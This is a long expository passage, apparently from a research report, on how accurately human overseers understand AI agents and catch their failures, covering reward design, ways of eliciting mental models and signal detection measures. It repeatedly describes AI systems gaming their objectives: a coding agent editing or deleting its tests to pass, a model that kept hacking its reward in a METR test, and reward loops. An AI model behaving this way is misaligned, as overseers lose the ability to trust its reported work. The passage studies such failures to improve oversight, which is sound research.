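People who give rewards themselves also misjudge how an agent will use them. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of teaching. A teacher who uses rewards as reinforcement expects the learner to collect as much reward as it can, so must make sure the right behaviour earns the most. A teacher who uses rewards as messages expects the learner to treat each reward as a sign that it did the right thing, and to work out what the teacher wants.

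The researchers designed a task in which these approaches lead to different results. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and must reach a house in the top right corner. The correct route goes up twice and right twice, avoiding a garden that covers the other four squares. A teacher who praises every correct step clearly signals the right route. But a dog that only maximizes praise can earn more by repeatedly stepping forward and back than by entering the house, which ends the round. Such a loop is called a positive reward cycle.

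In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on 24 single moves, using a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Thirty-six created at least one positive reward cycle. A dog that walked up the path, cut through the garden and returned to the start would have earned 1.20 points per lap on average, even after subtracting any punishment for entering the garden.

Other participants trained one dog over several days. They did not know that the researchers had programmed it to improve regardless of their feedback. Participants gave smaller rewards as the dog improved but kept giving them. After two perfect days, the same lap still earned 0.67 points on average, and its total reward stayed clearly above zero until the dog had completed seven perfect days. Participants judged the dog's current ability very accurately (an average correlation of 0.95) but judged its day-to-day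 improvement much less accurately (0.44).

The last set of experiments used programs that actually learned from the feedback. In each of three versions, 180 people trained one of six programs. Four programs maximised reward, and two treated feedback as evidence of what the participant wanted. Participants taught both types to stay on the path, but had much more success getting the second type to finish the task. The reward-maximising programs walked back and forth collecting praise, and participants did not start praising those steps less. The programs that were best at maximising reward tended to be the hardest to train.

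Participants believed they were training a dog or, in one version, a child, and both may well understand praise as a message. Ho and colleagues did not test how people teach a learner described as an AI system, but they note that people who understand reinforcement learning also commonly create such loops by mistake. The loop that the CoastRunners boat found in its lagoon is one example.

### What people overlook when they write rewards

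Training in reinforcement learning does not reliably prevent these errors. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with such training, mostly graduate students, a task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent on a small grid must avoid being hungry for as much of the time as possible. Food and water are in different corners, and the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Fifty-three percent chose rewards that did not lead to the intended behaviour in every layout.

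The most common cause was that people rated how good each state was and forgot that rewards add up. Eighty-three percent rated the states this way, while about 30 percent mentioned accumulation. One participant chose sensible-looking rewards of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Under these rewards, the agent's best strategy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 per step, or up to 60 points over the 200 steps of a game. If it goes for food, it may become thirsty while still hungry and lose a point for every step back to the water.

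Most people would not have discovered the problem by watching an easy case. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 still worked when they were in opposite corners. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) had argued in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers think of particular training situations, and that a reward that works in those may cause unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

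Designers still often rely on watching agents learn. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same for all eight publications whose authors described their design process. It also found that only one of ten papers on self-driving fully described the reward and related settings. Overseers may therefore have trouble finding out what an agent was rewarded for.

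Rewards that each look right can add up to surprising results. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) uses an example in which a safe drive earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs 50. A car that crashes on one drive in ten earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points per drive on average, so it scores higher than a parked car. Someone who looked only at the large penalty might think it ruled out such driving.

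To reveal mismatches like this, the researchers compare how a person and a reward function rank pairs of outcomes:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ranks as equal, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ranks as equal. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means opposite rankings. In one study, 11 practitioners picked a reward function that trained a good agent 41 percent more often when they had this score. The sample was small and the task was again Hungry Thirsty, but the result suggests that people can recognise what they want more easily than they can work out what a reward function will produce.

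Language models now write many reward functions, and according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), these typically far surpass the ones people write. People still have to judge the resulting behaviour, and they can't see everything that matters. Two of the paper's authors watched videos of trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark score for simple jobs such as pressing a button (0.78), but weakly for robots that care for patients (0.36) and for humanoid robots (0.26). One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

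### How these misreadings could affect detection

None of these studies measured whether a misreading made people miss failures or raise false alarms. The effects in this table are inferences from how each misreading would direct an overseer's attention:

| Misreading | Failure it could hide | False alarm it could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration is aimless | The agent keeps returning to a loophole, and the overseer dismisses this as chance | The overseer stops a healthy training run because the agent "isn't learning" |
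| Visible success means the agent has learned the task | The agent has learned a different goal that gives the same result in training | One exploratory error looks like lost knowledge |
| The agent has its subgoals in the wrong order | A badly set penalty keeps the agent stuck, and the overseer waits for it to sort out its priorities | A sensible detour looks like a confused plan |
| The agent cares about safety | The agent ignores a hazard that costs it no reward | A close but reliable pass by a hazard looks like recklessness |
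| Rewards are messages | The agent repeats praised steps and never finishes, while its rising score looks like understanding | The agent gives up a small reward for a larger one later and seems to ignore feedback |
| A good reward ranks states correctly | The agent settles in a fairly good state and never does the task | The agent passes through a bad state on the way to a better one |

If these inferences are right, an overseer who equates success with learning would be suspicious at the wrong time. They would worry most early in training, when clumsy behaviour is normal, and relax once the agent performed well. But goal misgeneralization is hard to see when an agent performs well, as it was in CoinRun until the researchers moved the coin.

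Overseers could test some of these beliefs directly. They could switch off the agent's random moves to see what it has learned so far, which would help them tell exploration from a failure to learn. To test whether an agent is cautious, they could run it in a simulation with an added hazard that doesn't reduce its reward and see whether it avoids the hazard.

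## Eliciting a mental model and scoring its accuracy

Most of the researchers who studied thermostats, social-media feeds and learning robots wanted to know what people believed. To test whether accurate beliefs help overseers catch failures, a researcher also has to turn each overseer's beliefs into a score. Elicitation is any procedure that puts a person's mental model into a form others can read or score. In Norman's terms, it produces C(M(t)), the researcher's reconstruction of that model.

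Researchers in explainable AI have collected many of these methods. They develop systems that give reasons for their outputs, so they have to test whether the reasons help people understand. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) describe the strengths and weaknesses of ten methods. They recommend using more than one, because a person may do well on one and badly on another.

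### Interviews and thinking aloud

In a structured interview, the researcher asks prepared questions about how the system works, often after the participant has used it. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, researchers usually elicit mental models of computer systems this way or by questioning people while they do a task. Coders then sort the transcript into themes or break it into separate statements, which they can compare with an expert's account. Interviewers can follow up a surprising answer, but the results depend heavily on their skill. A question can also create a belief, as one of Kempton's did when it led Bill to come up with self-regulating thermostats.

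An interviewer who asks only how a system works may not learn whether the overseer knows how it can fail, which matters most for oversight. The overseer of the invoice agent might correctly describe how it reads files and runs tests but not know that it could change the tests. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* reports that after a field study of eight petrochemical panel operators, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues widened their definition of a mental model to include how the system fails and what workarounds exist. Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking people to imagine when the software might give wrong answers or make bad decisions. However, asking this before a detection test may change the result, because the question may prompt overseers to look for failures they would otherwise have ignored.

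In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking while they use or watch the system. The transcript links their beliefs to particular moments, and coders score it as they would an interview. How much people say depends on the format. In Hilpert and colleagues' first study, participants who watched six short clips made about three times as many statements as those who watched the same learning process in two long videos. Only nine people took part, but the difference suggests that the number of correct statements is not a reliable measure of knowledge.

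Thinking aloud may also change how people think. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked 11 people to talk while they judged the fat content of meals with an AI system's help. Eight preferred explanations based on similar meals, whereas most people who had done the same task without talking preferred lists of ingredients. The researchers suspect that talking made participants analyse the explanations more carefully. The difference could also arise because the 11 were mostly graduate students and the silent participants were online workers. If talking did make people more careful, overseers who think aloud during a test may check more carefully than they would at work.

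### Drawings, card sorts and networks

A researcher can also ask people to draw the system's parts as boxes and connect them with arrows. In a concept map, each arrow has a label, so two boxes and the arrow between them form a statement, such as "test results determine the reward". The researcher counts how many of these statements match an expert's map. Drawing lets people show many kinds of relation, but it takes time, and people may leave out what seems too obvious to draw. A good drawing also doesn't guarantee good predictions. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study by St-Cyr and Burns in which people with adequate diagrams were no better at predicting what the system would do.

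In a card sort, the researcher writes concepts on cards and participants group the ones they think belong together. The researcher then compares the pairs each person grouped with those an expert grouped. This is quick, but it shows only that someone connects two concepts, not how. An overseer who knows that the agent earned its reward by passing tests would put "reward" with "tests", but so would one who thinks it lost points for running too many tests. The cards may also introduce concepts that the participant had never considered.

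Pathfinder networks extract more structure from judgements of this kind. Participants rate how closely each pair of concepts is related, and a program converts the ratings into distances. It then removes the direct link between two concepts if there is a shorter indirect path. The length of a path with k links is

W(P) = (w₁ʳ + w₂ʳ + … + wₖʳ)^(1/r),

where each w is the length of one link. Researchers usually set r to infinity, which makes the length of a path equal to its longest link. Suppose an overseer's ratings place "reward" 1 unit from "tests", "tests" 2 units from "editing test files", and "reward" 4 units from "editing test files". The longest link on the path through "tests" is 2, which is less than 4, so the program removes the direct link between "reward" and "editing test files".

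To score the network, the researcher compares it with a reference network:

C = X / (T − X)

The score is X / (T − X), where X is the number of links the two networks share and T is the sum of their link counts. Two networks with ten links each that share five of them score 5 / (20 − 5), or 0.33. A score of 1 means the networks are identical.

*Pathfinder Networks for Measuring Operator Mental Model Structure* (Politowicz, Sato and colleagues, 2022) tested this method on 48 students. Each student read 13 slides about air transport and a fictitious autopilot. The last three slides gave half the students more detail about the autopilot, including two possible causes of failure in collision avoidance, and gave the other half background on air transport. All the students then rated the relations among eight concepts. Those who had read the extra autopilot slides shared more links with the researchers'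 reference network (5.2 on average, against 4.4). Their C scores, which also account for links the networks don't share, were not reliably higher (0.37 against 0.32).

The software asked students to rate every pair twice, and their two ratings differed for more than half the pairs, although the average difference was only about 0.8 points. Researchers also check a network's coherence, or whether the ratings fit together. If someone rates A as close to B and B as close to C, then A should be fairly close to C. Coherence runs from −1 to 1. A value below 0.15 may mean that the person does not understand the concepts, but a bored participant could also score that low. Only 58 percent of the students with basic training and 79 percent of the others reached 0.15.

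Some evidence links these scores to performance. Rowe and Cooke (1995), in *Measuring mental models*, compared thinking aloud, diagrams, relatedness ratings and a laddering interview, in which people list a system's parts and connections from memory. Three of the four predicted performance, and the laddering interview and the ratings did so independently of each other. *Mental Models and the Acquisition of a Complex Skill* (Munoz Galvez, 2014) describes a 1996 study by Rowe, Cooke and others in which 19 Air Force technicians explained how they would repair a fault. Technicians with better networks gave better answers. But they already knew that something was broken, while an agent's overseer has to notice this first.

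Research on teams suggests that the method used to measure mental models matters more for some outcomes than others. In *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) combined 23 studies of how similarly team members think about their work. Teams with more similar mental models performed better whichever method the researchers used, but only methods that represent how knowledge is organised, such as networks, predicted how well members worked together. This evidence applies only indirectly to the accuracy of a single overseer's mental model, because team members can think alike and share the same mistake.

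### Teach-back and quizzes

In teach-back, the participant explains the system in their own words. To score the explanation, Hoffman and colleagues break it into concepts, the relations between them, and propositions, which are complete statements. In their example, an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions, one of which is that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft.

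The researchers suggest calculating the percentage of the user's explanation that also appears in the expert's. That percentage falls when the user adds false beliefs, but not when the user leaves things out. A user who states only three of an expert's six propositions still scores 100 percent. The researcher therefore also needs the percentage of the expert's explanation that appears in the user's, which is 50 percent in this example. Neither measure gives more weight to beliefs that help the user catch failures. Knowing that the invoice agent was rewarded for passing tests is probably more useful for this than knowing which programming language it prefers.

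A rubric can give more points to important beliefs, and researchers have used one to grade descriptions of a game-playing agent. But a grader may still reward fluent writing. Explaining a system, as people do in teach-back, also improves their understanding of it and can correct their tendency to overestimate how much they know. This makes teach-back useful for training, but the test may change the knowledge it is supposed to measure.

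Researchers can also ask participants to judge someone else's explanation. In a "glitch detector" task, participants look for errors the researcher has put into the explanation. In ShadowBox Lite, they list what is good and bad about it, then compare their list with an expert's. Both tasks can expose what Hoffman and colleagues call knowledge shields, arguments that let people keep an oversimplified idea. Bill's exception for sophisticated thermostats was one such argument.

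All comparisons with experts assume that a correct account exists. Munoz Galvez notes that experts often have different mental models, partly because there may be several good ways to do a complex task. Even an agent's developers may also not know what goal training produced. Researchers can still check an overseer's beliefs about documented facts, such as the reward, the training tasks and the files the agent can edit. They would need to experiment on the agent to judge beliefs about its goal.

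Quizzes are the easiest method to score. Politowicz and colleagues gave their students ten true-or-false questions, four of which covered material that only the group with extra autopilot training had read. That group averaged 6.3 correct answers and the other group 5.3. Guessing would average 5, so even the better group showed little knowledge. Quiz questions can also reveal what matters. In *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), participants rated the relevance of three features, including parchment colour and word count, to an AI system's decisions. People who had never thought about word count could still rate it. The researchers reduced this problem by first asking participants to predict the system's decisions.

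### Predicting what the system will do

In a prediction task, participants see new cases and say what the system will do with each one. The score is the percentage they get right. The task does not require an expert's account of how the system works, and people who can't put their knowledge into words can still do well. Hoffman and colleagues advise asking for a confidence rating and a reason with each prediction, because a correct answer may be a guess.

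In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,250 Americans to 25 algorithms that ranked political Twitter posts, about 50 to each. In the exposure phase, participants studied a feed with highly ranked posts at the top and low-ranked posts at the bottom, and tried to work out the rule. In the training phase, they saw ten pairs of new posts, chose which post in each pair the algorithm would rank higher, and learned whether they were right. The test phase had 30 more pairs without feedback. Participants then described the rule in their own words, and two researchers rated from 0 to 3 how closely each description matched the algorithm.

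Popowski and colleagues proposed that people can predict an algorithm only if it meets three conditions. Its concept must be available, meaning that it comes to mind easily. It must be compact, so that people can think of it as a single idea. It must also be aligned, meaning that the person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way. These examples from the experiment show how an algorithm could meet all three conditions or fail one:

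| Algorithm | Posts it ranked highest | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | Those with the most likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing quality | Those that a language model rated as best written | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commas | Those with the largest share of commas in their punctuation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Split quality | Well-written or badly written ones, depending on their number of likes | Yes | No | Yes |
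| Noisy likes | Those with the most likes after random changes to the counts | Yes | Yes | No |

Participants predicted correctly 85 percent of the time when an algorithm met all three conditions and 54 percent of the time when it did not. Guessing would give 50 percent. Their accuracy was 79.6 percent on the least predictable algorithm that met all three conditions and 61.6 percent on the most predictable of the others. Meeting only one or two conditions did not reliably improve accuracy. Complexity mattered less, since people could predict a language model's ratings of writing quality but not a simple count of first-person pronouns.

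Part of this result follows from how the researchers built the algorithms. They made some of them unaligned by adding random noise, which nobody can predict. They also chose each pair from the top and bottom eighths of the ranking, which made the differences unusually clear. The results for commas and pronouns are more informative, because those rules were exact and anyone who noticed them could have applied them.

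Participants whose description fully matched the algorithm predicted 97.5 percent of the pairs correctly, and those with a strong but incomplete match 90 percent. Participants with completely wrong descriptions averaged 55 percent. Finding the right idea was therefore harder than applying it. Only 133 of the 1,250 gave a fully or strongly matching description, and 125 of them had seen one of the five algorithms that met all three conditions. The others often relied on familiar ideas. When the ranking did not use likes, replies and similar counts, 44 percent of participants still thought it did. More than 50 people described adding features after the practice questions proved their first idea wrong. Many of the resulting theories were hard to disprove because they listed several features without a rule for combining them.

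Some participants predicted well with the wrong model. Eight percent scored at least 80 percent although their descriptions of the algorithm matched it weakly or not at all. One woman got 87 percent right by putting the post with fewer words first, but the algorithm she was predicting used a formula based on likes, retweets and views. Two others scored almost perfectly by ranking posts lower if they were 15 to 17 days old, while the algorithm counted first-person pronouns. The features happened to be correlated in these posts. For example, ranking by likes gave the same answer as ranking by replies for every pair.

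CoinRun has the same problem, because people with different beliefs about the agent's goal will make the same correct predictions until someone moves the coin. To measure understanding, a researcher must therefore include cases where a correct model and a plausible wrong one lead to different predictions. For the invoice agent, such a case could be a job where the error is not in the file named in the failing test.

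### Why a prediction score may not measure error detection

A high prediction score can mislead when failures are rare. If an agent succeeds on 95 of 100 jobs, an overseer who always predicts success scores 95 percent but catches no failures. Researchers can avoid this by scoring predictions about failures separately. Popowski and colleagues note that detecting errors often requires knowledge of a system's internals, because users need to know what the system is doing when it fails to achieve its goal. They did not test whether their participants could detect errors.

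Buçinca and colleagues tested whether results from a prediction task carry over to real decisions. They used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI system that judged, with 75 percent accuracy, whether each meal contained more than a certain percentage of fat. They tested two kinds of explanation, one showing four similar meals and the other listing the ingredients the system had recognised. By looking closely, people could sometimes find a mistake, such as churros with chocolate that the system had identified as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

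In the first experiment, 183 participants knew the correct fat content and predicted the AI system's decision. Researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for the task that people would actually do. In the second experiment, 102 other participants decided for themselves whether each meal exceeded the limit. Of these, 65 saw the AI system's recommendations with both kinds of explanation, and the other 37 saw no explanations. Both experiments compared the two kinds of explanation:

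| Correct answers | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI system, all meals | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI system when its explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Making the decision when the AI system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Making the decision when the AI system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Neither the prediction task nor participants' opinions indicated that people would catch more errors when they saw similar meals. In the decision task, 63 percent preferred the ingredient lists and people trusted them more, although they caught fewer errors with them. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They think the two tasks gave different results because predicting what the AI system will do forces people to study it, while someone making a decision can accept its recommendation without thinking hard.

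A prediction score measures what overseers can work out when a researcher makes them pay attention. Catching failures also depends on whether they use that knowledge when nobody asks them to, since an overseer deciding whether to accept a coding agent's work can skip the checking. Buçinca and colleagues compared kinds of explanation rather than individuals, and different people did the prediction and decision tasks, so their study can't show whether people who predict well also catch more errors.

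People can also perform well with a poor understanding of the system. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment by Berry and Broadbent in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well, although their understanding of it was limited and sometimes wrong. A researcher therefore can't treat either performance or understanding as evidence of the other without first testing how closely they are related.

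### How many overseers a study needs

The most direct way to test whether overseers with more accurate mental models are better at catching failures is to measure both in the same people. Each overseer completes a test of their mental model and then reviews an agent's work, some of which contains failures. The detection score has to account for false alarms. The researcher then calculates the correlation, r, between the two scores. It is 0 if the scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly.

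Measurement error makes this correlation look smaller than it is. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people and not chance. A researcher can estimate it by giving people two versions of the same test and correlating the results. The expected correlation is then

observed r = true r × √(reliability of score × reliability of detection measure).

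Suppose the true correlation between mental-model accuracy and failure detection is 0.5, the mental-model score has a reliability of 0.7 and the detection measure has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.5), or 0.30. Statisticians call this reduction attenuation.

Detection measures are likely to be unreliable because each overseer usually sees only a few failures. In Buçinca and colleagues' decision task, the AI system made six errors, three with each kind of explanation. That is enough to compare large groups' averages, but a person who catches all three errors with one kind of explanation may have been lucky.

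The smaller the correlation, the more overseers a study needs. A common approximation for the number required is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh r)² + 3.

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 is for 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting the correlation if it exists. Artanh converts r to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal. With perfect measures and a correlation of 0.5, about 29 overseers would be enough, but after attenuation the study needs about 88.

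More reliable measures can reduce the number of overseers needed. If the researcher doubles the number of comparable failures each overseer sees, the reliability of the detection measure should rise from 0.5 to about 0.67. The observed correlation would then be about 0.34, and 65 overseers would be enough. Longer tests tire people, though, and an agent that fails unusually often may make them more suspicious than they would be at work.

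By this standard, many studies of mental models are small. With 19 participants, as in the study of Air Force technicians, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that researchers could elicit mental models from only 10 to 12 representative participants and, if the models align with performance, measure only performance in later studies. A group of that size can reveal common misunderstandings, but 12 people would give only about a 15 percent chance of detecting an observed correlation of 0.30. Using performance as a substitute for mental models also can't show whether understanding improves detection, because it assumes that the two are related.

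### Ability, task skill and cause

Even a strong correlation may arise because people who learn quickly both understand an agent better and are better at finding mistakes in its work. In an experiment co-authored by Robert E. Wood, people managed a simulated product over fifteen weeks. Participants with higher ability had more accurate mental models, and participants with more accurate models performed better. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019) conclude in *Domain-General Models of Expertise* that cognitive ability predicts job performance even after extensive experience, so testing only veteran overseers would not remove the problem.

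A researcher who measures ability can estimate how much of the correlation remains among people of equal ability:

partial r = (r_MD − r_MA × r_DA) / √((1 − r_MA²)(1 − r_DA²))

Suppose that the mental-model score and detection have a correlation of 0.30, and that each has a correlation of 0.5 with ability. The partial correlation between the score and detection, controlling for ability, is (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.07, so almost all of the apparent benefit of understanding would be due to ability.

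Task skill needs its own measure for the same reason. Before overseers learn anything about the coding agent, the researcher could ask them to find errors in programs written by people. Measuring ability and skill still leaves other explanations possible. The measures are imprecise, so some of the influence of ability and skill will remain. Interest in AI or willingness to work hard could also raise both scores.

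It may also be unclear whether an accurate mental model helped overseers catch failures or catching failures made their mental model more accurate. Overseers who catch an agent editing its tests learn something about the agent, so if they take the mental-model test afterwards, they score higher partly because of what they caught. Testing them before the review avoids this, but the questions may alert them to the failures. A researcher can randomly assign half the overseers to take the test before the review and the rest to take it after, then see how much the order matters.

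To find out whether understanding causes better detection, a researcher has to change what people know. Politowicz and colleagues did this with slides. Both groups read the same amount, but only one read more about the autopilot, so the extra knowledge did not come with extra reading time. Rismani and colleagues' two videos about the writing assistant served a similar purpose. Random assignment should make the two groups equal in ability and skill, apart from chance differences. Politowicz and colleagues did not measure performance and recommended that future studies do so. A study of overseers could add a test with real failures and record how long each person spends checking.

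The experiment still needs the mental-model score. If trained overseers catch more failures but score no higher, the lesson may only have made them more careful. If their scores rise but they catch no more failures, either the knowledge does not help with those failures or they did not use it. The researcher can learn more by planting two kinds of failure, one that the lesson should help overseers catch and one that it should not. If overseers improve equally at catching both, greater care is a more likely explanation than better understanding of the agent.

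## How a mental model turns into detection

An overseer can understand an agent well and still miss its failures. To catch a failure, the overseer has to choose where to look, form an expectation, notice something that doesn't fit it, attribute the mismatch to the agent, and act. A wrong mental model can cause an error at any of these steps.

### From knowledge to action

In the invoice case, an overseer's beliefs about the reward affected where they looked first. A wrong belief can lead them to read the agent's neat comments and never open the test folder. An overseer may also hardly look at all after a long run of good work, a tendency researchers call automation complacency.

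The overseer then needs some idea of what to expect. Kandul and colleagues (2023) describe predictability, a person's ability to foresee an AI system's output, as a prerequisite for human control because it lets people detect and prevent mistakes. But an overseer who only predicts that the agent will rewrite the invoice file will see nothing odd when it does. They also need to know that a sound repair would change the shared currency library. Knowing what sound work looks like depends mostly on task skill, while a mental model of the agent suggests how its work is likely to fall short.

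A visible mismatch can look normal to someone with the wrong mental model. If overseers think the agent only tidies tests, they may assume a deleted test is routine cleanup, much as some Facebook users assumed that friends missing from their feeds were posting little. Other mismatches are not visible to the overseer. For example, nobody can see that the new code fails on real invoices until someone runs it on them.

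An overseer who finds a wrong total might still blame a vague request or a colleague's earlier change instead of the agent. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that people who use generative AI are often unsure whether they or the tool caused an error. An overseer who believes that the agent can't edit tests will suspect a colleague when a test has changed. Someone who expects the agent to cheat at every opportunity may make the opposite mistake and blame it for a colleague's change.

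In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues write that effective oversight depends on access to the relevant facts, the power to change what happens, self-control and fitting intentions. A mental model doesn't give the overseer that power, but it does influence which remedy they choose. Someone who thinks the agent was careless may tell it to be more careful, which made no difference in the METR test where a model kept hacking its reward. Stopping the agent can also be the wrong response. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, counts halting work that breaks no written rule as a false alarm and recommends raising the matter with whoever is responsible for the decision.

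Since each step depends on the ones before it, the success rates multiply. If an overseer completed each of the five steps nine times in ten, they would catch 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of failures. If a lesson made one step certain to succeed, they would still catch only 66 percent. Better understanding may therefore have a small effect on detection unless it improves a step that often fails.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

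Signal detection theory separates an overseer's sensitivity from their criterion, so researchers can tell better judgement from greater suspicion. Psychologists and statisticians developed it in the 1950s to study decisions such as whether a faint tone was present. In the theory, every case gives the observer some evidence that something is wrong, and the observer raises an alarm when the evidence passes a threshold, which is the criterion. Failures give more evidence on average than sound work does, but the amounts overlap, so any threshold lets some failures through or stops some sound work, and usually does both.

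In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose applying the theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, including both inaccurate and unfair outputs. To study unfairness this way, researchers have to choose a standard of fairness, because without one they can't tell a correct alarm from a false one. Overseers of agents face a similar problem when nobody has defined what counts as a failure. Langer and colleagues also distinguish between the influences of the task, the system and the person on detection. An overseer's mental model is part of the person, but the system also affects how easily they can form an accurate one.

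The theory uses two rates. The hit rate is the share of failures that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound actions that they flag. Sensitivity and the criterion are then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. An overseer with a d′ of 0 can't tell failures from sound work at all. An overseer with a positive c needs more evidence than a neutral observer before raising an alarm, and one with a negative c needs less.

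Suppose three overseers each judge the same 1,000 actions, of which 20 are failures:

| | Overseer A | Overseer B | Overseer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 24.4% | 10% |
| Failures caught | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| False alarms | 98 | 239 | 98 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.535 | 1.535 | 2.123 |
| Criterion, c | 0.514 | −0.074 | 0.220 |
| Share of alarms that are real failures | 11% | 6% | 14% |
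| Share of all judgements that are correct | 89.4% | 75.7% | 89.8% |

B and C both catch four more failures than A, so the number of failures caught would not distinguish them. B catches more only by being more suspicious, which adds 141 false alarms. C understands the agent better and raises no more false alarms than A.

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, since A and C differ by less than half a percentage point. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies signal detection theory to AI systems that support decisions, and argues that people can perform equally well with two systems while using different thresholds. Comparing values of c can also mislead when sensitivity differs, because c is measured from the midpoint between sound work and failures, and that midpoint moves when the two become easier to tell apart. C therefore has a lower c than A, although both flag the same share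 of sound work.

B isn't necessarily a worse overseer than A. Each extra failure B catches costs about 35 false alarms, which may be a bargain if a failure would send thousands of customers the wrong bill. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the threshold that produces the best results on average:

β* = [P(sound) / P(failure)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

Here V_CR is the value of correctly accepting sound work, C_FA the penalty for a false alarm, V_H the value of a hit and C_M the penalty for a miss. The overseer should raise an alarm when the evidence is more than β* times as likely to come from a failure as from sound work. With 20 failures in 1,000 actions, the first fraction is 49. If a miss mattered no more than a false alarm, the best threshold for someone with A's sensitivity would catch fewer than one of the 20 failures on average, because a lower threshold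 would produce too many false alarms. A's actual threshold is best if a miss matters about 22 times as much as a false alarm, and B's is best if it matters about 55 times as much.

A mental model can therefore affect the criterion as well as sensitivity. An overseer who thinks the agent gets one action in ten wrong would put the first fraction at 9 instead of 49 and raise far more alarms. If the true rate is one in fifty, many of those alarms will waste time, even if the overseer is right about how the agent fails.

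If an overseer catches all three failures in a small test, the hit rate is 1, its z-score is infinite, and d′ cannot be calculated. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of failures, which gives a hit rate of 3.5 / 4, or 0.875. Researchers correct the false-alarm rate the same way. They can then calculate d′, but the test is no more reliable than before.

### Choosing which actions to inspect

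The three overseers looked at every action, which few people supervising a busy agent can do. Suppose an overseer has time to inspect only 100 of the 1,000. The agent games its tests, so 15 of the 20 failures are among the 150 actions that touch test files, and the other five are among the remaining 850. An overseer who picks actions at random will inspect 100 × 20 / 1,000 = 2 failures on average. One who knows that the agent was rewarded for passing tests, and picks only from the actions that touch test files, will inspect 100 × 15 / 150 = 10. One who is convinced that test files are safe, and skips those actions, will inspect 100 × 5 / 850, or about 0.6.

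Meeting a failure is not the same as recognising it. With the hit rates of A and C from the earlier example, the results would be:

| How the overseer chooses | Failures met | Caught with A's 60% hit rate | Caught with C's 80% hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only actions that touch tests | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| At random | 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Only actions that do not touch tests | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In this example, knowing where to look matters much more than judging well what is there. An overseer with A's hit rate and a correct idea of where the failures are catches nearly four times as many as one with C's hit rate who picks at random. The advantage depends on the failures being concentrated. If they were spread evenly over the 1,000 actions, all three ways of choosing would do equally well. The overseer who inspects only test files cannot find the other five failures, however obvious they are.

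Researchers can easily confuse better searching with better judgement. If they counted every uninspected action as accepted, an overseer with A's hit and false-alarm rates would have a d′ of about 1.8 when inspecting test files and 0.8 when inspecting at random, even though the overseer's judgement of any single action would be the same. A study could separate the two by recording which actions people opened.

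### Error boundaries

Knowing where to look for an AI system's failures is a simple form of knowing its error boundary, which separates the situations it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines this boundary as a function that maps each input to whether the system's output is correct. A person's mental model of the boundary is another such function, based only on the features the person can see. Where the two functions differ, people accept wrong outputs or override correct ones.

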